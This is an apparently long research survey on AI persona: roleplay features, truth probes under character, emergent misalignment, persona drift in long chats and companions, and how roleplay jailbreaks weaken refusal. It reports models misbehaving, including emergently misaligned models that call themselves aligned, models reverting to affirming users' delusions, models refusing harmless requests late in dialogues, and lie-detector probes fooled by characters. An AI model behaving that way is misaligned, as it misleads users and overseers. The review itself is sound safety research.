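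If the Assistant's features stay active, something else has to explain why Poppy doesn't sound like a chatbot describing a dog. Danilov and colleagues attribute this to a state they call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model writes as the character rather than commenting on it.

The main evidence in Gemma is a pair of features at layer 9. One seems to mark the start of a performance. It fired in 7.7% of Assistant samples, over 90% of samples for each roleplay persona, and every user-requested story. The other stays active through long stretches of a character's speech. It fired in 4.3% of Assistant samples and at least 97.5% of samples for Jamy, Poppy and the robot, but only 45% of samples for Jane, whose style is closest to the Assistant's.

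Llama has a single feature with much the same effect. When the researchers suppressed it, a Llama model playing an elven archivist introduced itself as an expert in information management, but when they amplified it, the model said it was honoured to serve in the library's hallowed halls.

Gemma sometimes enters this mode without being asked to play a character. The speech feature fired in 23% of Assistant samples where the user expressed stress and 16% where the user expressed anger. Some of the replies had stage directions and theatrical phrasing. Steering against the feature moved them back toward the Assistant's normal style.

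To see how the mode develops, Danilov and colleagues had another language model play the user in ten-turn conversations, 12 emotional and 12 neutral. In the emotional ones, Gemma's feature jumped on the first turn and stayed high, averaging 72% of its usual roleplay level. Llama's started at zero, reached its usual roleplay level by the fourth turn and then levelled off. Both features barely activated in the neutral conversations.

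The researchers chose the emotional prompts from those that had already triggered the mode in Gemma, which makes Gemma's immediate jump less surprising. The models still differ, however. Llama's feature fired in none of the 7,500 single-turn Assistant samples, so testing only single messages would have missed its rise over four turns.

A high immersion reading doesn't guarantee odd behaviour either. In three of the emotional conversations, Llama kept repeating safety refusals. Danilov and colleagues suggest that other mechanisms, perhaps including those for refusal, can override the mode. This would fit the actor interpretation. But they tracked only the immersion features in these conversations, so it's unclear whether the Assistant's features stayed active as immersion rose.

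### Does Darwin's world become the model's?

A model could keep the Assistant's manners and still take on a character's beliefs. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this with 15 personas from the past. Ten were real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

The dataset for each persona contains 120 false claims that the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Because all of these claims are false today, a probe that detects only modern truth should treat the two sets alike.

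They gave the model its persona in four ways, from lightest to heaviest:

- A system prompt describes the character's identity, era, manner and limits of knowledge.
- In-context examples give up to 32 questions and first-person answers about the character's life without naming the character.
- Persona fine-tuning trains the model on 300 answers in the character's voice.
- Character training uses a short written account of the character's voice and worldview. Developers train the model to prefer replies that fit the account, then train it further on the character's descriptions of itself.

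For comparison, they also produced emergent misalignment, mainly by training the model on bad medical advice rather than insecure code, with no character assigned.

Sturgeon and colleagues trained their truth probe on 800 true and 800 false statements, then rescaled its output so that false statements scored 0 on average and true ones scored 1. They also tested the model's behaviour in two ways. In one test, they inserted a false claim as the model's own statement, then objected that many experts disagree, to see whether the model would defend it. In the other, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim.

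The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Method | Change in truth reading | Defends the false claim | Reasons from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Prompting and in-context examples also changed what the model said but barely changed what it represented as true. The prompting result is more informative because the model took on the prompted identity in every test. With 32 in-context examples, it did so only about half the time, so the small effect there could just mean that the model often didn't adopt the role.

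Persona fine-tuning provides the strongest evidence for the actor reading. The fine-tuned model identified as the character 98.4% of the time, and its answers were much more in character than with a prompt alone, but it usually gave up the character's false beliefs when challenged. It often stayed in the role while doing so, answering as a character who had changed its mind.

Character training went further than the lighter methods. It made the model treat the character's false beliefs as more true and deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The lighter methods showed no comparable loss of modern facts in the truth readings. An actor playing Darwin should still know about DNA, so the character seems to be starting to replace the Assistant.

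The three numbers for the truth reading aren't strictly comparable. The figures for persona fine-tuning and emergent misalignment measure how far a set of false claims moved after training. The figure for character training, +0.124, is the difference between how far accepted and rejected claims moved, measured at layer 30. At that layer, Sturgeon and colleagues found that a truth probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on text in chat format. At layer 56, where the probe works better, the difference was +0.201 with a probe retrained on the new model and +0.04 with the original probe. The ordering in the table is plausible, but the exact position of character training is uncertain.

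### False beliefs that suit the character

Every method of inducing a persona lowered the probe's truth readings of false claims, but less for claims the character would accept than for claims it would reject. This counts against the simplest actor reading, in which a role affects only the output. At layer 56, the gap between the two kinds of claim was 0.86 for a system prompt, 0.46 for in-context examples, 0.93 for persona fine-tuning and 0.56 for character training. These values are on the probe's original scale, not the 0-to-1 scale used in the table.

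So the model's reading of "aether transmits light waves" does depend on whether Darwin is speaking, but the model is still far from treating the claim as true. After persona fine-tuning, claims the character would accept that are false today averaged 0.43 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.86 for those that are true today.

Some of the effect may come from historical context in general. Sturgeon and colleagues repeated the in-context test at layer 30 with biographical facts about the wrong characters, and Llama still showed a gap of 0.67, compared with 0.88 for facts about the right one. Wikipedia-style facts with no persona gave a gap of about 0.33. In the smaller model Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right character produced a positive gap.

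The fine-tuning result is also weaker than it seems, because Sturgeon and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model with its persona prompt, and such a prompt produces most of the gap by itself. When they used a retrained probe and the 0-to-1 scale, the gap for persona fine-tuning disappeared.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) raises another concern about the probe, which is that Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the user's turn, where the model isn't the one making the claim. Sturgeon and colleagues report that moving the statements to the model's turn made little difference. But von Klinski and colleagues wanted false claims that models had written in character, so they built a dataset of 8,916 responses from three models. Its 15 personas included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from George Orwell's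 *1984*.

Their hardest test put correct and false answers under the same persona prompt, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting the prompt. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranked a random correct answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on plain true and false statements, much like the one Sturgeon and colleagues used, scored only 0.607. Some lie detectors scored well below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate the character's false answers as more honest than the correct ones.

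von Klinski and colleagues traced part of the problem to training data in which true answers were usually also the ones that followed instructions. In one of their tests, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer obeyed it. The plain-statement probe scored 0.070 there, so it was almost always fooled. They then trained a new probe that included examples in which the system prompt demanded wrong answers. It scored 0.976 on the persona test.

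This supports the actor reading, since the activations of a model playing a flat-earther evidently still contain enough information to show that the Earth is round. It also gives a less interesting explanation for some of the gap between accepted and rejected claims. A claim that fits Darwin also fits a prompt asking the model to play him, so a probe that doesn't distinguish truth from obedience to the prompt would score it higher. Sturgeon and colleagues partly answer this, since the direction that separates accepted from rejected claims was almost perpendicular to their truth direction.

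Even a score of 0.976 doesn't show that the model still represents itself as the Assistant while playing a character. The researchers kept only questions that the Assistant answered correctly, so the Assistant's beliefs matched the facts throughout the dataset. The probe may have detected knowledge that any character can draw on rather than the Assistant's point of view.

### A character that training puts there

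In emergent misalignment, the model takes on a bad character without being asked to, and that character seems to be one it could already play. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Steering toward it made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in models that training had misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a similar result with a small group of directions that were present before the harmful training. Removing them from the activations throughout training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4%.

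Sturgeon and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of training also changes what a model represents as true. The +0.28 figure is the average for two categories, denial of historical atrocities and praise for the people behind them. Ordinary factual errors moved by only 0.01, so the training hadn't just blurred the difference between true and false. Training set size doesn't explain the result either, since training on the character Ada Lovelace moved the truth reading by 0.17 and training on bad medical advice moved it by 0.44, with 7,049 examples each.

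But the replacement is partial at most. Those two categories moved the most of the 13 tested, and false claims endorsing violence moved by only 0.03. The Llama model gave misaligned answers to just 6% of open-ended questions. It also defended false claims about ordinary facts at high rates, so some of its stubbornness is unrelated to a malicious worldview.

Sturgeon and colleagues emphasize that harmful training rotated the truth direction. The cosine similarity between the original and new directions was 0.58, compared with 0.97 for persona fine-tuning. However, the 0.58 was measured at layer 56 and the 0.97 at layer 30. When they compared the persona methods at layer 56, the similarity was 0.82 for persona fine-tuning and 0.40 for character training. By this measure, character training changed the truth direction more than harmful training did, so the rotation can't be what distinguishes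 emergent misalignment.

A model can also behave harmfully while identifying as an aligned AI. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned one fit it better. Models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice or bad medical advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice chose the aligned description every time.

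The models that called themselves aligned were not much safer. When the researchers took the worst of ten answers to each question, the legal model was harmful on 92% of questions, the security model on 97%, and the insecure-code model on 65%. When shown one of its own very harmful answers beside an alternative, the insecure-code model recognised its own only 14% of the time. In a preliminary analysis of the activations, Weckauff and colleagues found that the directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly perpendicular. The Assistant can apparently keep describing itself the same way after its behaviour has changed.

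### Emotions follow the current speaker

If the Assistant persists while the model plays a character, it might have an emotional state separate from the character's. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 tracks each speaker's emotions. They generated dialogues between a human and an AI and chose the two speakers' emotions independently, so that an excited human might talk to a melancholy AI. They then extracted directions for 171 emotions, separating the current speaker's emotions from the other participant's.

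The model's directions for the current speaker's emotions were nearly perpendicular to its directions for the other speaker's. Neither set was specific to the Assistant. The direction for "sad", for example, was much the same whether the human or the AI was speaking, and the pattern held when the researchers renamed the speakers Person 1 and Person 2 or presented the dialogue as a story that the Assistant was telling. These directions therefore differ from a role probe, which detects whether a piece of text comes from the user, the assistant or some other participant.

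Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for an emotional state that would stay with one character even while the character talked about something else. They trained a probe on dialogues in which speakers hid or didn't express their feelings, and it did well on similar dialogues. On ordinary documents, though, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. The researchers suspect it had learned quirks of the training data. They say the model might still store such a state in a form that a simple probe can't read, or retrieve it from earlier tokens when needed.

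The model therefore seems to use the same mechanisms for emotions whichever character is speaking, so a new persona could take them over without displacing anything reserved for the Assistant. This counts against a strong version of the actor reading, in which the Assistant has its own feelings while playing a character. It counts less against the version that Danilov and colleagues' results support, in which a set of habits and some information about being an AI persist.

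### Which reading fits which change

The actor reading fits best when a user or developer prompts the model to play a role. In that case, many of the Assistant's features stay active, the model drops most of the character's false beliefs under mild pressure, and a good enough probe can still distinguish the character's errors from the truth. The reading also fits light fine-tuning on a character's voice, which changes how the model talks much more than what it represents as true.

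The replacement reading fits emergent misalignment better, though not completely. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a summary of the theory by Marks and colleagues, compares replacement to a child learning to bully and role-play to a child playing a bully in a school play. The comparison explains why training on insecure code does much less broad harm when the prompts include a request for such code. It works less well for Weckauff and colleagues' legal and security models, which behave roughly like a bully who sincerely claims to be kind. Character training falls between a role and a replacement, and it deserves more attention than it gets, since developers use similar methods to create the Assistant.

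Bad advice given in character does the same harm even if the model represents it as false. For this reason, von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the Assistant would normally say, even when the model is faithfully playing a character.

Persona drift is the hardest case to classify because the model's parameters don't change as they do in emergent misalignment, but nobody has assigned the model a role either. Llama gradually slid into Immersive Simulation Mode, which shows that a model can start writing like a character without being told to. The truth-probe studies used isolated statements and single exchanges, but von Klinski and colleagues cite work in which truth readings shifted substantially over a conversation. Nobody has yet checked whether the Assistant's features and the model's representation of the facts both stay stable while a persona drifts.

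## Does the persona drift in long conversations, and what moves it?

An early experiment on persona drift tested personas assigned by system prompts, not the default Assistant. In *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two chatbots with assigned personas talk to each other. In Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B, the personas faded significantly within eight rounds. A later version of the paper, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), adds OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and calls the effect "instruction drift". This is a weaker claim, since a chatbot can stop following its prompt without taking on a different persona.

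Li and colleagues attribute the fading partly to attention decay. To process each token, a language model takes weighted averages of information from earlier tokens. The weights, called attention, always add up to 1, so the system prompt has to share them with every new message. If all tokens had equal weight, a 200-token prompt would get 50% of the attention after 200 tokens of conversation and 5% after 3,800. Real models don't weight tokens equally, but the prompt still shares attention with more and more text. Li and colleagues' remedy, split-softmax, guarantees the system prompt a minimum share of attention. It compared well with two strong alternatives, which is some evidence that attention decay contributes to the fading.

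### Assigned characters fade toward the Assistant

Models newer than Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also drift from their assigned characters. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller open models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. The character drifted over 28 turns. Extra prompts reduced the drift, but none eliminated it.

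Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, ran much longer dialogues of more than 100 rounds. They assigned seven models eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. In some dialogues the user interviewed the character about its life and tastes, and in others the user made practical requests taken from real conversations, such as for a shortbread recipe or a four-day trip to Lyon. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points, from start to finish, and asked the same test questions after each cut.

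The models' knowledge of the character, their style and their consistency all declined, especially when the user made practical requests. On a personality test, the models' scores moved away from the character's and toward those of the same model with no persona. Even the longest dialogues, at 60,000 to 110,000 tokens, fit within every model's context window of at least 131,000.

Attention decay alone would make the persona fade equally in two dialogues of the same length. But an interview keeps adding in-character text to the history, while a string of recipes adds text that fits the Assistant better than the vampire. This probably explains only part of the difference. When the test questions concerned the character's own background or expertise, the answers got worse at about the same rate in both kinds of dialogue.

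This drift made the models safer. Models with a persona at first complied with harmful requests more often than the plain model did, but they refused more of these requests as the dialogues went on, and their refusal rate approached the plain model's. In the interviews, they also began to refuse harmless requests more often.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured behaviour, but *The Assistant Axis* reports a similar return in activations during one conversation. Qwen 3 32B began far from the Assistant because the user's opening message had cast it as a broker of insider information. Requests for a fictional backstory moved its activations further away, and requests for practical explanations moved them closer. After enough explanations, they were back in the Assistant's range. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns, though it had consistently complied with earlier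 ones.

### The default Assistant drifts on some subjects

The default Assistant can also drift, and attention decay doesn't explain this as easily. Lu and colleagues tested for this drift in three models without a system prompt, so there was no instruction for the models to attend to less as the conversation grew.

The researchers chose four subjects: coding help, writing help, therapy-like conversations, and philosophical discussions about AI. For each subject they wrote five user personas, each with a short backstory and a habitual way of using chatbots. The model Kimi K2 then generated 20 topics for each persona, which made 100 conversations per subject. A language model played the user for up to 15 turns. The researchers repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user, and people read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural.

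At each turn, they averaged the activations over the model's replies and projected the average onto the Assistant Axis. The models drifted slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed in the Assistant's range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, the models moved well away from that range. All three models showed this pattern with all three simulated users.

Each point on the resulting curves averages only the conversations that lasted that long, so the later points can shift because some conversations have ended. A smooth decline might also hide sudden drops that happen at different turns in different conversations.

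Lu and colleagues then grouped the users' messages by meaning and looked at which groups came before the highest and lowest readings:

| Messages before low readings | Messages before high readings |
|---|---|
| Pressing the model to reflect on itself, for example by accusing it of hedging | Bounded tasks, such as writing a short checklist |
| Demanding that it describe what its experience is like | Technical questions |
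| Asking for a specific authorial voice, such as a rougher and more ironic one | Editing and refining a draft |
| Confiding something painful, such as hands that shook throughout a pottery class | Practical how-to questions |

The request for an authorial voice is the exception, which suggests that some writing tasks lower the reading even though writing conversations stay in range on average.

### How much the latest message explains

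The table suggests that the models are reacting to what the user has just written. To measure this, Lu and colleagues turned about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, to make two predictions from each message:

- where the model's next reply would fall on the Assistant Axis
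- how far that reading would be from the reading for the model's previous reply

The predictions accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation (R²) in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how that position changed from the previous reply.

These results would be expected if the reading depended mostly on the latest message. Suppose a message about grief always gives a reading of −1 and a coding question always gives +2. A message about grief then lowers the reading by 3 after a coding question but leaves it unchanged after another message about grief. The latest message determines the reading, but the change in the reading also depends on the previous message, which the regression doesn't include.

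A rough calculation gives numbers close to the measured ones. If the latest message accounts for 65% of the variation in readings, the rest is independent noise, and the effects of successive messages have a correlation of 0.5, then the best linear prediction of the change between successive readings, based on the latest message, would have an R² of about 0.12. The second result could therefore be this low without any accumulated drift.

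Lu and colleagues conclude that the reading depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before. The results fit less well with a model of drift in which each message shifts the reading and the shifts add up, because the latest message should then predict the change in the reading well.

They also point out that the user's message depends on the conversation so far. When a user complains that the model is "still hedging", the complaint reflects earlier replies. If those replies have caused a lasting change in the model, the message might predict the next reading without causing it. The regression also pooled messages about all four subjects, so part of its success may come from distinguishing messages about code from messages about grief. It would be useful to know how well it predicts within therapy-like conversations alone.

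### Reaction or accumulation?

To separate these explanations, researchers could insert the same message, such as a request to fix a spreadsheet formula, into different conversations. If the model only reacts to the latest message, the reading should be about the same at the start of a chat, after 14 turns about coding and after 14 turns about grief. A lower reading after the grief conversation would mean the earlier turns have a lasting effect. Making that conversation longer without changing its tone would then show whether the effect grows.

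Researchers would also need to separate the user's influence from the influence of the model's earlier replies. They could do this by keeping the user's messages the same and replacing the model's replies with more typical Assistant ones. If the persona reading then moves back toward the Assistant, the model has been drifting partly in response to its own words.

The existing evidence from activations is only suggestive. In the insider-trading conversation, it took several ordinary requests to bring Qwen back into range, so the history may have had some lasting effect. In emotional conversations, Llama's feature for Immersive Simulation Mode also took four turns to reach the level it usually has in roleplay. But the requests and the emotional messages could have changed from turn to turn, so in both cases the model may have been reacting only to the latest message.

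Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran an experiment close to the proposed one, using assigned personas. They kept the test questions the same, and the answers fit the character less well as the history grew. They also wrote or selected the user's messages in advance, so the user couldn't adapt to the model. This is good evidence that history affects behaviour, at least when a character competes with the Assistant persona.

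### Long coding sessions

Fifteen turns may cover a lot of casual use. The dialogues of more than 100 rounds in *Persistent Personas?* were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. But Microsoft said that Bing's problems began at about fifteen questions, and programmers now keep a single session going for far longer than that.

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 57 real sessions donated by 29 users of Claude Code or Codex CLI, tools that let a model edit files and run commands. The sessions ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns. The comparison of 23 models used one session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 model steps.

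At 12 points in that session, they made a copy of the history, told the model to set the coding aside, and asked it a short question, such as what its favourite programming language was. They discarded the copy afterwards so that the question couldn't affect later measurements. They also asked the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each answer on a scale from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully Assistant-like), and the drift gap was:

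Δ = average score after filler − average score after the real session

In one example, the model said it had no preference after the filler but chose Python after the real session. For 17 of the 23 models, the gap was at least 0.30 points on the main set of five questions, which were about coding. The gap was smaller for nearly all of them on the full set of 25 questions, which also covered identity, experience, preferences and relationships.

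This drift concerns the default Assistant and shows up in behaviour. The latest message alone can't explain it, because that message was the same after the filler and after the real session. But the gap between the two was often present at the earliest point and didn't grow steadily. It also remained after compaction, when the tool condenses the history to save space. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had similar effects, so the kind of text in the history seems to matter more than how the particular session unfolded.

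The 9,643-step session is weaker evidence against accumulation than its length makes it seem. Ding and colleagues describe the context as about 30,000 characters long, far less text than such a session produces. If the model saw a similar amount at every point, it had little extra history in its context by the end.

The filler is also an imperfect baseline, because a page of nonsense might make a model more guarded than usual. Scores from different judge models agreed only moderately, but a separate analysis of features such as hedging, expressive phrases and length found much the same shift.

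*CONTEXTECHO* and *The Assistant Axis* tested different kinds of replies, which may explain why they seem to disagree about coding. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues read activations while the model was helping with code, whereas in *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask the model about itself. A model could remain close to the Assistant while fixing a bug and still answer a personal question more freely. Naming a favourite language is also a small change in manner, and Ding and colleagues explicitly don't assume that any underlying persona has changed.

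### When both speakers are models

Conversations between two models show what happens without a human steering. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models, some of them two copies of the same model, debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They turned each reply into a text embedding, so they measured behaviour rather than activations.

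Debates between copies of the same model started in roughly the same region of the embedding space but moved apart, and each model's debates tended to end in their own region. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like, because a system with an attractor settles into the same state from many starting points. The pattern remained when the copies were neutral discussants rather than a supporter and an opponent. Selected debates also ended in similar regions when the researchers repeated them with different random seeds.

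Those repeats are better evidence that the regions are separate than the score Ko and Geiping use. Their score is the average squared distance between one model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour, divided by the spread of the first model's own replies. It can't fall below 1, because the average squared distance between two groups always equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. Two identical groups would score 2, and the models score from 1.50 to 4.08.

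When different models debated each other, Claude Haiku 4.5 drew its partners toward its own habits, such as commenting on the discussion itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

Ko and Geiping also recount a more extreme case that Anthropic reported in 2025. In more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with very few words. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. Each copy may have responded to the other's warmth with slightly more warmth, so that a small tendency grew with every turn without any change in the model's parameters. Researchers still understand the phenomenon poorly.

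These results raise a concern about Lu and colleagues' drift experiment, because its users were also played by models. A model that tends to introspect might lead the other model to introspect too. Lu and colleagues used three different models as users, which makes it less likely that the habits of one model produced the result, but doesn't rule out a habit that chatbots share. Luz de Araujo and colleagues make a similar objection to experiments like Li's, where the effect of a long dialogue is hard to separate from the effect of talking to a model. Lu and colleagues agree that a study with human users would help.

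### Companions and care assistants

Drift from an assigned persona matters most in products that people return to for the same character. *Best Friends, Not Forever* (Wu, 2026) tests for such drift with ANCHOR, an audit of AI companions covering 2,008 synthetic conversations, 27 assigned personas and four models. The audit also varies how often the user and companion interact and what kind of memory the companion has.

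Wu used a 102-item questionnaire and separate judgments of individual turns to check whether the companion stayed in character. He tested whether it remembered the relationship with 110 multiple-choice questions about the conversations. No combination of model and settings reliably preserved both. Accuracy on the memory questions averaged 44.4%, and recall of the user's own state was close to the 25% expected by chance with four options. None of the memory systems or context settings consistently fixed the problem.

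The questionnaire and the turn-by-turn judgments often disagreed about whether the model had kept its persona, and the results also depended on which evaluator scored them. Leins and colleagues cite similar earlier work in which models described their persona correctly when asked directly but expressed it less and less in open conversation. A company that checks its companion by asking it who it is could therefore miss drift that users notice. The personal questions in *CONTEXTECHO* could miss drift for the same reason.

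*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) shows when drift happened in 449 sessions with voice assistants for older adults. The assistants departed from their assigned role in 160 of the sessions and in 455 of 4,338 turns. In five of the six session types, drift was rare at the start and most common in the later middle. During check-ins about memory and thinking, for example, it reached 30% of turns 70–80% of the way through the session.

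Drift was not most common at the end of conversations, as it should have been if it simply built up with length. It also varied with the type of session. Physical wellness sessions had the highest rate, while the rate in sessions about people's pasts never went above 6% in any tenth of the conversation. The subject seems to matter, as it did in Lu and colleagues' experiment, although here talking about one's life kept the assistant unusually stable.

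*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) audited companion conversations for drift. Over four weeks, GPT-4.1's replies changed, and it probed less into what users told it. The mix of emotional states that users expressed stayed stable, and the change remained when the analysis held that mix at its first-week values. The drift is therefore less likely to be a simple reaction to users than the drift in Lu and colleagues' regression. Still, users in the same broad emotional state may have said different things in week four than in week one.

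### Corrections that wear off

*Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) tested several corrections in conversations where a model had begun to affirm a simulated user's delusions. If the model reacted only to the latest message, one firm correction should be enough to stop it affirming them, at least until the user changed the subject. The study tested the default Assistant and measured behaviour, using small samples and mostly one model, Claude Haiku 5.5, with some runs on DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen.

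On the fourth turn, Luthra told the model to be honest, told it that its replies had made the user more confident, or asked it to assess its own conduct. Each intervention made the model push back on the user's claims, but it was affirming them again within a few turns of the user returning to them.

The model criticised the same claims correctly when Luthra presented them on their own, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain its failure to object. Presenting the user as a senior figure had no clear effect, and neither did removing the emotional and existential content. The second result is a little surprising given how strongly emotional disclosures lowered the readings in *The Assistant Axis*, but one small test on a single model isn't conclusive.

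Luthra's best explanation is that the model continues the pattern of its own earlier replies, and a short correction can't outweigh a long history of agreement. He hasn't tested this, and the results also fit a simpler explanation, in which the correction changes the model's behavior and the user's next few messages change it back. Replacing the model's earlier agreement with polite doubt, while keeping every user message the same, would help distinguish the two explanations.

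A longer conversation can also make a model more careful. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) examines how conversation history shapes chatbots' responses to delusional beliefs. 404 Media reported that the safer models became more cautious as the conversation went on. Claude and the newest GPT model did best, while Grok and Gemini did worst. This could still fit Luthra's explanation, because a model that expresses doubts early on can build on those doubts later.

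## What happens inside the model when someone tries to replace its persona?

Most conversations in which the Assistant drifts are in good faith. An attacker can cause a bigger change much faster by telling the model at the start that it is a character who would gladly help with something harmful. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues tested three models on 1,100 pairs of such a character and a harmful question, sampled from an existing collection that covers 44 kinds of harm. The models gave harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they were asked the questions without the character.

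When steering toward the Assistant blocked one of these attacks, the models usually gave a harmless answer on the same subject rather than refusing. For example, a model playing an environmental extremist suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of sabotage. Steering away from the Assistant raised the rate of harmful responses only slightly, perhaps because the attacks already worked so often.

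A model's position on the Assistant Axis therefore affects whether an attack works, but this doesn't show that the attack moves the model along the axis. The insider-trading conversation with Qwen 3 32B is more direct evidence, because the reading was low as soon as the attack began and recovered after ordinary how-to questions. Lu and colleagues don't count this as persona drift. They see the recovery as a sign that familiar requests pull a model back toward the Assistant.

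Even after the recovery, Qwen helped with the next harmful request, for a fake passport, in about half of the reruns. That request was different from the earlier ones, so it's hard to tell how many of the refusals came from the recovery and how many from the request itself.

### A new character or a weaker refusal?

A model told to play a villain might comply with harmful requests because it takes on the villain's values, or because the attack weakens whatever normally makes it refuse, regardless of which character is speaking. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) found evidence for the second explanation in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*.

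For each harmful request, they wrote a harmless one with the same topic and form. They averaged the model's activations over each set of requests and subtracted, which gave a contrast between harmful and harmless. They did this for the plain requests and again for the same requests inside a roleplay attack. If r is the plain contrast and δ is the contrast under attack, their score is:

ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

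A score near 1 means the contrast along the original direction is about as strong as it was without the attack, and a score near 0 means it has almost vanished. For example, if r = (2, 0), then δ = (1.8, 1) scores 0.9 and δ = (0.4, 1) scores 0.2.

The researchers computed the score at the tokens of the request and at the tokens that mark the start of the model's reply. In successful attacks, the contrast stayed strong at the request but weakened at the start of the reply, more than it did in attacks the model refused. So the model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction had less influence on its reply. Reversing some of the changes at the start of the reply restored refusal, which shows that those changes contributed to the attacks' success.

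Chowdhury and colleagues also divided each attack into a description of the character, a scenario, and instructions about how to respond. A part that had little effect alone could have a large effect when combined with the others. An attack that looks like a change of persona may therefore depend heavily on the scenario or the instructions.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) separates the two effects by steering. When the researchers amplified the direction for refusal, roleplay attacks succeeded 38.0% of the time. When they instead removed the direction that the roleplay prompt had added, the attacks succeeded 79.5% of the time, because the model dropped the character without starting to refuse. Doing both lowered the rate to 17.5%. However, the evidence that both interventions are needed comes from models that aren't transformers, the attention-based networks behind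 most chatbots. In those models, the roleplay direction pointed partly away from refusal, while in the transformers it pointed partly toward it.

Even a harmless persona can make a model easier to attack. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested seven older open models. They kept three attacks fixed and changed only the system prompt, which gave the model one of five ordinary personalities. With one attack, a conscientious personality raised the success rate against Llama 2 7B from 2% to 58%. With another, the same personality raised it by 4 percentage points, and with the third it made no difference. Without an attack, none of the personalities led any model to comply with a harmful request.

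Chance alone could nearly account for a result that Park and colleagues emphasize, that at least one personality did worse than no personality in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. If the six conditions differed only by chance, one of the five personalities would do worst five times out of six, or in 17.5 of the 21 combinations. The size of the changes is better evidence, as is the finding that a model's position along a refusal-related direction strongly predicted whether an attack would work.

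Conscientiousness is also one of the traits at the Assistant end of Lu and colleagues' map, so a conscientious model could plausibly score normally on the Assistant Axis and still be much more vulnerable than usual. A persona monitor would need to measure refusal separately to detect this.

### The "evil" direction during an attack

The Assistant Axis can't distinguish a villain from other characters, but a persona vector for malice might. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, using a version of Qwen 2.5 14B that they had trained to give malicious answers to health questions. They attacked it with prompts whose framing suited the malicious character but did not mention role-play.

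The prompts drew usable harmful instructions from the retrained model 81% of the time and never from the original. During successful attacks, the retrained model's activations had a high projection on the "evil" direction. When it refused a direct harmful request, the projection stayed near its baseline. Su and colleagues found the same pattern in a second model, which they had trained to become malicious only when a trigger phrase appeared.

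This comparison changes both the framing and the outcome, because only the successful attacks had the special framing. The researchers also averaged the activations over the model's replies, so they were comparing harmful instructions with refusals. The "evil" direction might respond to the content of the reply rather than the character giving it. A better test would have compared the successful attacks with the 19% that failed despite the same kind of framing. Su and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational.

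It is also unclear how far the result applies to ordinary chatbots, since the original model resisted every one of these attacks. The retraining had already given the model the character that the prompts brought out. Characters that weren't malicious could also make the model vulnerable. A version trained to make up facts very confidently gave harmful instructions 81% of the time when the prompts suited that character. A monitor that read only the "evil" direction could miss such a character.

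### Long runs of planted examples

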